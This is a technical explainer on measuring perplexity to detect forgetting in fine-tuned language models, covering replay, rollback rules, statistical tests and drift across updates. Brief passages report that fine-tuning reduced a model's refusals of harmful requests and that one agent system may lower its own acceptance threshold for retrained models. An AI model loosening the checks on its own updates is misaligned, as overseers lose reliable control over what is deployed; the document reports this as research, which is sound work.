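This is the basis for the claim that early stopping can't avoid forgetting. Stopping sooner reduces forgetting, but only by moving the model back along the line, so it also learns less. The effects also reached beyond Wikipedia text. Of 50 harmful requests, the original model refused 32, the version trained on news 24, and the one trained on OpenOrca 16.

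A straight line through Kalajdzievski's runs can't show that forgetting is unavoidable, however well it fits, because the runs all used nearly the same recipe. They varied in data, number of steps and size of the LoRA matrices, but none mixed in original text. In Bethune and colleagues' runs, adding 1 per cent of original text hardly affected how well the model learned the new domain, yet for arXiv it cut the part of the rise above E to a quarter. The two papers measure forgetting differently, so their numbers aren't interchangeable. Still, if a model can learn as much while forgetting far less, the amount it learns doesn't determine how much it forgets.

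Changing the learning rate can have a similar effect without any original text. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, with various learning rates and batch sizes (the number of examples per step). The run that scored best on tool use beat a run with a lower learning rate and batch size by 1.03 percentage points, or about one question on the 97-question test, but scored 9.27 points lower on a broad set of earlier abilities. A developer who compared these runs only on tool use would have chosen the model that had forgotten more.

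Early stopping is therefore a weak remedy for forgetting when the other training settings stay the same. If loss on the probe text is rising too fast, a developer can restart with a lower learning rate or mix in some of the original training text, and may not lose much performance on the new task.

### Replay when the original text is unavailable

Replay means mixing old material into new training. The old material can be the original data or an imitation of it generated by the model. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on educational web text, then fine-tuned it on mathematics. Replay nearly eliminated forgetting, and text sampled from the model before fine-tuning worked about as well as the original data. The most effective version penalized any change in the model's predictions on the replayed text, as measured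 by KL divergence.

They also tried this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which Meta had trained to follow instructions. Given only the marker that opens a document, the model still produced text that looked like pretraining data, such as the start of a medical abstract or Python code. The researchers fine-tuned the model on Verilog, a language for designing computer hardware, and measured forgetting with three knowledge and science tests. Penalizing changes in the model's predictions almost eliminated the loss of accuracy, whether the penalty was applied to the model's own text or to pretraining data from another model, OLMo 3. Ordinary training on the OLMo 3 text caused more forgetting than no replay at all, perhaps because the model then had another new dataset to learn.

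Substitute text can work well with a suitable method. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that one setting cut the forgetting from LoRA more than sevenfold on average, without reducing learning on the new task.

*Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses rising loss to decide which old text to replay. At each step, the method scores old passages by how much their loss has risen since pretraining, and new passages by how much the model still has to learn from them. It then trains the model on the highest-scoring passages from both groups. At the start, no old text qualifies because the model hasn't forgotten anything. By the end, old text made up 19 to 32 per cent of the training data, depending on the model and domain.

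With a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model and legal text, this method limited the rise in loss to 0.071, compared with 0.125 for a fixed 10 per cent of replay, for the same amount of learning. Task scores dropped by an average of 4.9 points instead of 6.7. Since loss rose by 0.125 even with 10 per cent of replay, Bethune and colleagues' figure of 1 per cent is not a safe rule for every kind of training.

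After further training on German text, loss tracked task scores less closely for Qwen3.5-9B than for Nemotron. The researchers had Nemotron's original training data, so the probe text and the replayed text both matched what the model had learned. For Qwen3.5-9B, they had to use Nemotron's data as a substitute.

| Method | Rise in loss | Drop in task scores (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.419 | 10.8 |
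| Fixed replay, 32% | 0.019 | 3.9 |
| Replay on Demand | 0.028 | 6.1 |
| Replay on Demand, smaller reference model | 0.013 | 4.7 |

Replay reduced the rise in loss by at least 93 per cent but the drop in task scores by only 43 to 64 per cent. The method with the smallest rise in loss did not have the smallest drop in scores. A perplexity ratio of 1.03, which most developers would accept, accompanied a drop of about six points in task scores. Thede and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the substitute text, which was less closely tied to the abilities they tested. The measure is therefore most likely to mislead when a developer uses the same substitute text for both replay and probing.

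These newer results also raise doubts about whether larger models forget less, as Bethune and colleagues' formula predicts. Without replay, loss rose by 0.483 in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, slightly more than in the 9-billion-parameter one, although task scores fell slightly less (by 9.1 points). *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that larger models lost a greater share of their performance. Bethune and colleagues tested no models above 1.27 billion parameters, so their formula is weak evidence about models many times that size.

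### Better models can be more fragile

Longer pretraining usually lowers a model's loss, but it can also make the model easier to damage. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in one pretraining run. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens was initially better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both had the same kind of instruction training, the longer-trained model was up to 3 per cent worse on a test of following instructions and about 2 per cent worse on ARC.

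To find out why, the researchers pretrained much smaller models on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens of web text from C4. They then changed the weights by fine-tuning or adding random noise, and measured perplexity on C4 again. They chose perplexity because it is smoother and less noisy than accuracy, especially for small models. At a fixed noise level or learning rate, the rise in perplexity grew steadily with the length of pretraining.

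The base model also improved with longer pretraining, so perplexity after the disturbance fell at first and then, when the disturbance was large enough, began to rise. The increases caused by the disturbance are differences rather than ratios, but the pattern would be at least as strong in ratios because the starting perplexity was falling.

Springer and colleagues explain the turning point with a simple linear model that learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². It also gives random noise something new to disrupt, which raises the expected loss by 2dγ²σ, where d is the dimension of the data and γ is the size of the noise. The net change is

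(2dγ² − σ) × σ

Learning a strong feature reduces the loss by more than the disturbance later adds back. Once the remaining features are weaker than 2dγ², the reverse is true for each new one. Real language models are much more complicated, but the calculation shows how the same process can improve a model's predictions and make it more fragile.

Marek and colleagues point to another cause of forgetting: a small model can run out of capacity. They trained models with 6 million parameters on English and Spanish text, then fine-tuned them on Spanish. With replay, a model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English. A model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish, even with replay.

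A developer choosing between two base models should therefore compare their perplexity after fine-tuning. The model that starts with lower perplexity may end up worse if its perplexity rises more, but it may still end up better if its initial lead was large enough. The developer also shouldn't assume that a learning rate that was safe for one model will be safe for a successor with longer pretraining.

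### Suppressed or erased

A model may become worse at predicting some text because the relevant knowledge is gone or because fine-tuning has taught the model not to use it. Loss on the probe text doesn't distinguish between these two causes. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, separated them by removing one kind of text from training and tracking the model's loss on that text.

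The first experiments used an artificial language in which every symbol could expand in several interchangeable ways, like a set of synonyms. After pretraining on the full language, the model trained further on text that used only half the synonyms. It soon stopped producing the others, and its loss on text made from them rose. But when the missing synonyms appeared only in the context, the model could still use them to predict an allowed continuation. That ability deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training.

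The researchers found a similar result with natural language. They pretrained a small model on passages in English or French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100, the model had almost stopped writing French, and its loss on French text was rising. Its ability to use French context to predict English text started to fail only after about 100 steps. The model recovered French immediately if the researchers put French back into the training data before that point, but relearned it much more slowly if they did so later.

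Even in the middle of a French passage, the fine-tuned model assigns high probability to English words, which raises its loss on the French text. Loss on a French probe text would therefore have indicated severe forgetting while the model still had most of its French. Marek and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by beginning each passage with a label for the collection it came from. Without the label, a model that had shifted probability toward text from a different collection would have had a higher loss even if it had forgotten nothing.

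Suppression and erasure also respond differently to the learning rate. In the artificial language, the number of steps before suppression was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the number before erasure was inversely proportional to its square. Suppression comes from many small changes in the same direction, whereas erasure comes from random movements that partly cancel. A learning rate ten times lower would delay suppression tenfold and erasure a hundredfold. This may partly explain why Joshi and colleagues could preserve old abilities with lower rates.

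It is uncertain how far the result extends to large models. In code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, Luo and colleagues found the same separation only in some cases. A developer who sees a large rise in loss can still run a test based on their method, by briefly retraining a copy of the updated model on the old kind of text. If the loss falls back almost at once, most of the knowledge was probably still there. The model still needs repair, since users get little from suppressed knowledge, but the repair may be quick.

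### Surprising tokens in the training data

Perplexity can also give some warning of forgetting before fine-tuning starts, if the developer measures it on the new training data. Training on a token raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. This factor is 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9, and 0.99 for one with a probability of 0.01. Text with many low-probability tokens should therefore move the model further from where it started.

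In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested this by fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B on short Python problems. They left some tokens out of the loss calculation, so the model still read them but did not learn to predict them. The table gives the average relative change in scores on other tasks, such as mathematics and science questions. A token's perplexity is 1 divided by its probability, so a threshold of 2.5 excludes tokens with a probability below 0.4.

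| Tokens excluded from the loss | Change on other tasks |
|---|---|
| None | −38.2% |
| Random 25% | −8.6% |
| Least surprising 25% | −7.9% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 (6% of tokens) | −2.9% |
| Perplexity above 2.5 (24% of tokens) | +0.4% |

Excluding the most surprising 6 per cent of tokens worked better than excluding a random 25 per cent. This is good evidence that these tokens do disproportionate harm, but they can't explain all of the damage, because excluding any quarter of the tokens removed most of it. The ordinary fine-tuning run was also unusually destructive, making the model about 22 per cent worse even at the Python problems it was training on. With a learning rate 200 times lower, ordinary fine-tuning reduced scores on other tasks by only 4.7 per cent.

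Excluding surprising tokens helps partly because it makes the weight changes smaller. In Llama 3 8B, it reduced the norm of the change from 17.75 to 0.55. Wu and colleagues then used standard methods against overfitting to keep the changes nearly as small without excluding any tokens. Scores on other tasks still fell by 3.5 to 11 per cent, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

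Another way to avoid surprising tokens is to have the model write its own training answers and keep only the correct ones. On the Python problems, Llama 3 8B's own answers had an average perplexity of 1.16, compared with 4.83 for the human-written ones. Training on its own answers raised its scores on other tasks by 3.1 per cent, while training on the human-written ones lowered them by 34.7 per cent. Generating and filtering the model's answers took 16.8 hours of GPU time. Finding and excluding the surprising tokens in the human-written answers took under five minutes, and training on the remaining tokens lowered the other scores by only 0.2 per cent.

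## Rules for stopping training or undoing an update

Measuring perplexity protects a model only if someone acts on the result. The rules for acting should be set before training starts, because a developer who has spent a week on an update can easily find reasons to dismiss a small rise. They should state how large a rise to tolerate, how certain to be that it is real, and which earlier version of the model to compare with.

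### The procedure

The check itself is simple enough to automate:

1. Choose the probe documents and keep an unaltered copy. Fix the tokenizer, the length and overlap of the windows, the number format and the version of the scoring software.
2. Score the earlier model, and save the total log loss and the number of tokens for each document.
3. Save everything needed to restore the earlier model, and practise restoring it.
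4. Score each candidate (a checkpoint saved during training, or a finished update) on the same documents with the same settings.
5. For each document, subtract the earlier model's average loss per token from the candidate's. Average these differences and calculate their standard error.
6. Compare the result with the limit, then accept the candidate, carry on training, stop, or restore the earlier weights.

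Saving two numbers per document takes almost no space and allows the comparison in step 5, which can't be made from a single perplexity figure for the whole text. That comparison gives every document the same weight, while perplexity gives longer documents more weight because it averages over tokens. Cutting the documents to equal length, say 500 tokens each, removes this difference.

Scoring settings can change the loss more than the update does. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model so lightly that the loss on the tokens they were training it to produce changed by a few ten-thousandths of a nat. A single operation that ran differently in the training and serving software could change the loss by more than that. The original and updated models should therefore be scored with the same software, ideally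 the software that will serve users.

It also matters which file the developer scores. Sandha and colleagues trained LoRA matrices, which developers usually add to the original weights before release, rounding the sum to the release's number format. For this update, rounding removed 66 per cent of the norm in the 16-bit version of the model and 93 per cent in a version that mixed 8-bit and 4-bit weights. Anyone who scores the model before that step is scoring a model that nobody will use. (The researchers' own remedy was to apply the rounding throughout training, so that the loss always came from the weights they would release.)

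Step 3 is easy to skip. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating rollback as a recovery procedure and testing it in advance, because restoring a system may also require its old configuration, tool versions and memory format, and some of the system's actions may be irreversible. With a fine-tuned model, the old weights may be useless without the old tokenizer and prompt format, and compressed copies of the updated model may still be in use.

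### When to stop

Training can stop when loss on held-out examples of the new task reaches its minimum, before the model starts mostly memorizing its training examples. Loss on general text is usually lowest before fine-tuning and rises from there, so stopping at its minimum would mean not training at all. For general text, the developer has to choose the largest rise to accept in exchange for the new skill.

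Here is an invented training run:

| Training step | Loss on held-out task examples | Rise in loss on general text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.10 | 0 |
| 200 | 1.80 | 0.006 |
| 400 | 1.62 | 0.013 |
| 600 | 1.58 | 0.024 |
| 800 | 1.61 | 0.041 |

A developer who considered only task loss would choose step 600. If the developer also set a limit of 0.020 nats on the increase in general-text loss, they would go back to step 400 and accept a task loss 0.04 nats higher.

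Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested budgets of this kind in *FORGE*. Their paper presents a method for removing biased and toxic output and compares it with several others, including ordinary fine-tuning on a few dozen prompts. Fine-tuning made GPT-2 less biased but raised its perplexity fivefold. To test whether a better stopping rule would have made fine-tuning workable, they repeated the training and stopped each run once held-out perplexity passed a chosen multiple of its original value, or once the bias stopped improving. Their bias score measures how unequal the toxicity of the model's output is across demographic groups.

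| Limit on perplexity ratio | Final perplexity ratio | Reduction in bias | Epoch at the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.07 | 92.3% | not given |
| 1.2 | 1.23 | 82.6% | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.52 | 79.0% | 2 |
| 2.0 | 2.36 | 89.3% | 4 |
| 3.0 | 3.25 | 88.2% | 6 |

All four runs with a limit finished above it. We should expect this from a rule that only halts training, because the training step that broke the limit is kept. Going back to the last checkpoint within the limit would fix this, if there is one. The run with the strictest limit broke it in the first epoch (one pass through the training data), so a developer who saved checkpoints once an epoch could only have gone back to the original model.

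The extra damage also brought little benefit. The run with a limit of 1.2 removed more bias than the run with a limit of 1.5, and one version of FORGE removed 94.1 per cent with a perplexity ratio of only 1.03. A budget can limit the harm from a bad training method, but it doesn't improve the method itself.

### Telling a rise from noise

Suppose that a developer scores 1,000 documents before and after an update, and the average loss rises by 0.010 nats. The change varies from one document to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error of the average is then

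0.10 / √1,000 = 0.0032

and a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.004 to 0.016. The rise is almost certainly real. With only 50 documents, the standard error would be 0.014 and the interval would run from −0.018 to 0.038, so the same rise could easily be noise.

This precision comes from comparing each document with itself. Some documents are much harder to predict than others, and the standard deviation of the losses themselves might be 0.6 nats. If the developer threw away the pairing and treated the two averages as unrelated measurements, the standard error of their difference would be

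√(0.6² / 1,000 + 0.6² / 1,000) = 0.027

which is more than eight times as large. A rise of 0.010 would disappear into it. Matching the paired precision would take about 72,000 documents for each model.

Pairing can reduce uncertainty even more in practice. llama.cpp is a program for running language models on ordinary computers, and *Perplexity*, the guide to its scoring tool, includes results for Llama 3 8B. Compressing the model from 16 bits per weight to about 6 raised its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles by 0.022, from 6.232 to 6.253. Each perplexity has an uncertainty of 0.038. If the two are treated as separate measurements, their difference has an uncertainty of 0.054, more than twice the rise. The paired calculation lowers that uncertainty to 0.0019, so the rise is nearly twelve times its uncertainty. Reaching the same precision without pairing would take roughly 840 times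 as much text.

The standard error should be calculated with each document, not each token, as one observation. If an update damages a model's French, the model gets worse at predicting nearly every token in a French document, so counting each token as separate evidence makes the standard error too small. Counting 1,000 documents as separate evidence causes the same problem if they all come from ten websites.

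An average rise of 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.10 could come from small changes in both directions across most documents, or from ten documents that each got worse by a full nat while the other 990 stayed the same. Sorting the documents by how much they changed takes seconds and would show which happened.

### Choosing the limit

With enough text, almost any change in perplexity becomes statistically significant, so significance alone is a poor reason to stop training or undo an update. The llama.cpp guide compares two copies of Llama 3 8B stored in different 16-bit formats, which is about as harmless as a change can be. Perplexity rose by only 0.04 per cent, yet the rise was almost five times its uncertainty.

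A better rule compares the whole confidence interval with the budget. The developer accepts the update if the interval is entirely below the budget, rolls it back if the interval is entirely above, and scores more documents if the interval includes the budget. With a budget of 0.020 nats, the 1,000-document result passes even though the rise is real, and the 50-document result is undecided. Medical statisticians call the acceptance test a non-inferiority test and use it to check that a new drug is not unacceptably worse than an old one.

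A limit on the ratio of new to old perplexity is fairer than a fixed limit such as Yang and colleagues' 1,000, but the developer still has to choose the maximum ratio. Compression gives some idea of scale. In the llama.cpp measurements, a common 4-bit format multiplied perplexity by 1.014 for Llama 2 7B and 1.028 for Llama 3 8B, while a 2-bit format multiplied it by 1.11 and 1.56, respectively.

Carrying those numbers over to fine-tuning would be a mistake. The llama.cpp guide warns that fine-tuned models typically have higher perplexity even when people rate their output as better, so the project's developers mainly use perplexity to compare compressed copies of base models. The same rise in perplexity can also accompany very different amounts of damage.

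The developer can instead set the limit using harmless repeat runs. These train several copies of the model with the planned settings, but on text like the original training data, with a different random seed and text order each time. Any rise in perplexity in these runs comes from the training process, not the new material. If the developer does twenty such runs and sets the limit at the largest rise among them, another run of the same kind has a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding it. This method accounts for the variation between training runs, which the standard error across documents leaves out. Twenty runs take a lot of compute, but doing only five would raise the chance of a false alarm to 1 in 6.

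How strict to be depends on what mistakes cost. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives a simple condition for when a series of accept-or-reject decisions improves a system on average:

π × α × G > (1 − π) × β × L

Here π is the share of proposed updates that are beneficial, G is the average gain from those, and L is the average loss from the others. The rule accepts beneficial updates with probability α and harmful ones with probability β. Suppose half of all updates help by 1 point and half hurt by 3, and the rule accepts 90 per cent of the beneficial ones and 40 per cent of the harmful ones. The left side, the expected gain, is 0.45 and the right side, the expected loss, is 0.60, so the model gets worse on average. Cutting β to 20 per cent halves the expected loss to 0.30, and the model improves on average. When harmful updates hurt more than beneficial ones help,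 it makes sense to set a limit that rejects some beneficial ones.

### Many checks and slow drift

Checking a model more often produces more false alarms. If each check of a harmless run has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in 20 checks is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Successive checkpoints of one model on one probe text tend to share the same errors, so the real figure will be lower, but still likely well above 5 per cent. A crude correction is to divide the 5 per cent among the 20 checks, which allows each a 0.25 per cent chance of a false alarm. The measured rise in perplexity must then exceed the limit by about 2.8 standard errors, instead of 1.6, to trigger an alarm.

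Alternatively, the developer can respond to an alarm by scoring a second, reserved set of documents before undoing anything. This guards against false alarms caused by an unlucky sample, but it doesn't help with damage that neither set can reveal. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* points out that a second test adds nothing if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

More data doesn't correct a biased measure either. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* simulated a naive adoption rule on campaigns of ten candidate updates each. With a strongly over-optimistic evaluator, the rule led to harm in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns, whether the sample size was 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000.

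A more serious problem arises when a developer updates the same model repeatedly and compares each version only with the last one accepted. If the budget is 0.020 nats and every update adds 0.015, every update passes, but after 20 updates the loss has risen by 0.30 nats and perplexity by 35 per cent.

Small losses can add up over a series of approved updates, a problem drug researchers call bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for software that diagnoses patients. They scored each version on the share of sick people it identified and the share of healthy people it cleared, and allowed either score to fall by up to 0.05 as long as the other improved. The simulated manufacturer kept proposing versions that were 0.025 worse on one score and 0.0125 better on the other, alternating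 between the two, so every two updates lowered both scores by 0.0125. When each version was compared only with the last approved one, these updates kept being approved, and the final version was significantly worse than the original on both scores. Policies that compared each candidate with every previously approved version limited the decline.

Comparing only with the original model can also let bad updates through. In another of the simulations, the proposed versions improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The policy that used the original as its only reference approved almost everything, because even a bad version could outperform the original. This is less of a concern for perplexity on general text, which the original model usually predicts best. A fixed reference with a total budget will catch most drift. If an update lowers perplexity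 on the probe text, the improved model can become a second reference.

The guarantees that Feng and colleagues prove don't apply to a frozen probe text, because they require fresh data for each test. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that such guarantees also assume the data's statistical properties stay the same over time. Frozen documents never change, but the developer reuses them for every decision and will gradually settle on training settings that happen to score well on them. It is sensible to hold some documents back and score them only before a major release.

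Drift also shows up in experiments on language models. The method in *STABLE* (2025) accepts, shrinks or rejects each update in a series according to its KL divergence. With a limit of 0.7, the average divergence per update stayed between 0.25 and 0.45. But after eight updates, the final model's divergence from the original was 1.56, more than twice the limit.

The individual steps may even be too small to detect. Liu, Lu and colleagues (*In-Cell Learning*, 2026) write new facts into the small gaps that 4-bit rounding leaves around each weight, and periodically round the model again to make room for more. In one case, this second rounding changed the scores on four benchmarks by −1.3, −2.0, −1.5 and +1.3 points, each within one standard error of zero, so it would have passed any reasonable check. But the average score fell in all five cases they measured, by a mean of 0.80 ± 0.24 points.

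### What existing systems watch

Published systems that reject or undo updates mostly rely on task scores. For example, in *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026), a large language model retrains smaller ones after they make mistakes in use. By default, a retrained model must score at least 0.96 on the cases the old model got wrong, and get no more than two wrong from a set the old model got right. (The paper is inconsistent about whether exactly two errors are acceptable.) The agent may lower the 0.96 threshold if it judges that training can't fix the remaining errors.

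During its search, Pioneer Agent also goes back to the previous dataset and settings after any drop in score. This rule doesn't account for noise, so it will discard roughly half of all changes that make no real difference. Every attempt starts again from the base model, which avoids the drift caused by accumulating weight changes. In seven test scenarios with increasingly noisy data, the agent improved or preserved performance every time, while retraining on everything lowered it by up to 43 points.

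*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a safety filter that its developers retrain as new kinds of attack appear. They deploy a new version if its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, is at least 95 out of 100 on the new attacks and has dropped by no more than 5 points on any earlier kind. Because each version is compared with the one before it, this rule on its own would allow a loss of 5 points every round.

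A rule based on a task score can detect only the damage that the task measures. FORGE keeps an edit if the toxicity of the model's regenerated text has risen by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and otherwise rolls it back. In the GPT-2 experiment, it rolled back one of 17 edits. But in Llama-3.2-1B, edits that passed this check raised perplexity by 20 per cent, which the rule could not detect because it checks only toxicity.

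Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, use the probability of the edited fact as a stopping signal. Editing methods such as MEMIT first search for an internal value that will make the model produce the new fact, then change the weights. The search usually continues long after the fact has become the model's top choice. After editing with AlphaEdit, for example, Llama3-8B gave its new facts an average probability of 0.75, compared with 0.49 for facts it had learned in pretraining. "Most-probable early stopping" ends the search as soon as the new fact is the most probable answer to every version of the prompt used in the search. This cut editing time by 39 to 76 per cent, and after 10,000 AlphaEdit edits it raised the combined editing score from 61.9 to 72.8. With MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the models also kept their general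 abilities for longer. However, the signal doesn't measure those abilities, so it can help developers avoid excessive edits but not decide when to undo one.

*Admissible Perturbations in Piecewise-Smooth Computation* (Wang, 2026) uses a much stricter check. A controller trains a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on programming tasks and tests every proposed weight change at 10,000 positions in 1,000 fixed documents. It accepts the change only if the model's top prediction stays the same at every position, the KL divergence from the original model is at most 0.00002 at every position, and the loss on selected training tokens falls. Because the comparison is always with the original model, small changes can't add up unnoticed. The per-position limit also catches changes that an average can miss. One rejected change exceeded the KL limit sixteenfold at a single position, which would have added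 almost nothing to an average over 10,000.

After 40 batches of training without the check, the model exceeded the limit at 6,734 positions. It failed 38 of the 155 programming tests that the original had passed, and passed 18 that the original had failed. With the check, it still passed all 155 but no others, so it had gained nothing that the tests could measure. Ten batches later, the protected model's largest divergence was 99.9 per cent of the limit, which left practically no room for more learning. Training with the check was clearly better than training without it, but a looser limit might have worked better still, and Wang doesn't report trying one.

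Sandha and colleagues chose checkpoints by the size of the weight change, which requires no probe text. They tested four checkpoints of the 16-bit model on part of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. In the best checkpoint, the trained weights had moved by about 0.003 per cent of their norm, and checkpoints whose weights had moved further solved fewer tasks. They then picked a checkpoint for the 8-bit and 4-bit release by this figure alone, before running any evaluation. Four checkpoints are weak evidence for a rule, and Sandha and colleagues acknowledge that another model might need a different range.

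Small weight changes can still damage a model. Liu and colleagues took an update whose training had gone out of control and moved every weight back inside the narrow range around its original 4-bit value, but the model's perplexity was still 2.1 million. Measuring perplexity on almost any text would have revealed the damage, which the limit on how far each weight could move failed to catch.

Liu and colleagues tracked perplexity on WikiText (Wikipedia articles) and the LAMBADA passages while writing one set of facts after another into a model. They rely on LAMBADA for their main results because the replayed text came from the same corpus as WikiText, which made the WikiText figures look better than they should have. Their method would suit a rollback rule well, since each update is a separate file and subtracting it restores the released model exactly. But they treat the rise in perplexity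 as a tradeoff for new knowledge and don't use it to trigger a rollback.

No deployed system appears to have a documented rule for rolling back a weight update when perplexity rises. Hsu and colleagues tested limits that come close to such a rule, but used them only to make a fair comparison with their own method. The nearest equivalent in everyday software development may be the short perplexity tests that llama.cpp added to its automatic code checks (*CI*, 2023). Those tests can catch a programming error that spoils a model's predictions, but they aren't meant to check the weights. Companies may well use rollback rules privately, but without published records, outsiders can't tell how often a perplexity alarm leads to a justified rollback or how many harmful updates it misses.

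## How the choice of probe text changes the reading

Two developers who set the same limit on how much perplexity may rise can reach opposite decisions about the same update if they use different probe texts. The size of the rise depends on the text's subject and language, and on how well the model predicted the text before the update. It also depends on where the scoring program splits long documents and whether it adds chat markers.

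### Subject matter

Developers of compressed models often measure perplexity on the Wikipedia articles in WikiText. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested how well WikiText perplexity predicts damage to a model's performance on financial tasks. They compressed Llama-3.1-8B with four kinds of quantization and two of pruning, then tested each version on ten sets of financial questions. Six are classification sets, where the model must choose a label, such as whether a sentence about a company is positive or negative. The other four, which the paper groups as numerical, contain exam questions and calculations based on reports and tables. The averages below leave out one classification set on which every model was close to guessing.

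| Compression method | WikiText perplexity | Drop in classification (points) | Drop in numerical questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.22 | – | – |
| SmoothQuant | 7.33 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| GPTQ | 7.49 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| AWQ | 7.62 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Simple rounding | 7.96 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| SparseGPT (pruning) | 9.57 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| Wanda (pruning) | 18.17 | 18.9 | 40.8 |

Ranking the six methods by perplexity gives the right order for classification but misplaces GPTQ for the numerical questions. GPTQ has the second-lowest perplexity, but its score on those questions drops more than that of AWQ or simple rounding. A developer choosing between GPTQ and AWQ by WikiText perplexity would have picked GPTQ, which scored 3.8 points lower than AWQ on the numerical questions.

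Perplexity identified the two disastrous methods, so it misranked only fairly mild damage. But even when the damage is severe, a single perplexity score can't show which abilities were harmed. The model pruned with Wanda kept 71 per cent of its original classification score but only 35 per cent of its numerical score.

Subject matter may not be the whole explanation. Ye and colleagues scored most of the classification tasks from the probabilities of the possible labels, which is close to how perplexity works. For the numerical questions, the model had to write an answer of up to 2,048 tokens, and the worst pruned version rambled until it reached that limit on about 45 per cent of them. Perplexity on financial tables might also have missed some of this damage, but we don't know because Ye and colleagues measured perplexity only on WikiText.

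Fine-tuning also harms some subjects more than others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) covers several models trained to reason on a small dataset. In the 7-billion-parameter version of one of them, s1.1, forgetting was 12.1 points on questions about culture and 5.7 on general knowledge. In the 32-billion-parameter version, it was 7.5 and 2.3. These figures come from benchmark questions rather than perplexity, but they are a good reason to measure perplexity separately for each subject.

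### Distance from the changed content

Unlearning tends to damage a model most on text close to the material it removes. In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and built 100 sets of 50 passages for a model to unlearn. After each run, they measured perplexity on the removed passages, on other passages about the same topic, and on passages about the other nine topics. With two models and three unlearning methods, the average perplexity ratio always fell from each group to the next.

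They also wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages for one combination of model and method, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse.

| Text | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed passages | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% | 9.3 |
| Same topic | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.6 |
| Other topics | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.9 |

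The drops in accuracy come in the same order as the ratios. This is only modest evidence that perplexity tracks lost knowledge, because three items would fall into the right order by chance one time in six, and the last two drops differ by only 0.7 points. Su and colleagues don't present it as a general validation.

The developer wants the rise in the first row, while the rises in the second and third rows are side effects. A probe text about other topics would have shown only about two-thirds of the rise in log loss seen on neighbouring material. The texts on other topics were all English encyclopedia articles, so the effect on code and other languages is unclear. Gradient ascent is also unusually destructive. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity on the removed passages nearly 13-fold, while the ratios for the other two methods stayed between 1.05 and 1.65.

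Su and colleagues could partly predict the spread of damage before unlearning. They trained small statistical models to estimate how much of the rise on the removed text would carry over to a given evaluation text, using features such as similarity of meaning, wording and length. For Llama-3.1-8B with gradient ascent, the best model explained 82 per cent of the variation on topics left out of training, and 71 per cent on one other topic reserved for a final test.

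After ordinary fine-tuning, a text's similarity to the training task is a very poor predictor of how much the model's loss on that text rises. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, fine-tuned OLMo models on 85 tasks, one at a time, and measured the rise in log loss on up to 140,000 documents from the models' pretraining data. For OLMo-1B, they compared the rises with four measures of how closely each task was related to each document, including shared vocabulary, and found no correlation as high as 0.1.

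Instead, some documents were fragile almost regardless of what the model learned. Jin and Ren approximated the damage as

rise on document j after task i ≈ aᵢ × bⱼ

where a is how destructive the task is and b is how fragile the document is. This simple product explained more than half of the variation in the OLMo experiments. Adding two more products of the same form, which let particular tasks harm particular documents, raised the share to at least 69 per cent. The pattern was weaker in the newer OLMo2 models, where three products explained about 65 per cent.

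The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Unlearning directly targets particular passages, and Su and colleagues averaged over whole topics, including the targeted one. Jin and Ren tried to predict the damage to single documents, and most web pages probably look little like an instruction task. A developer can't tell in advance which pattern an update will follow, so it makes sense to probe both text close to the update and text chosen without regard to similarity.

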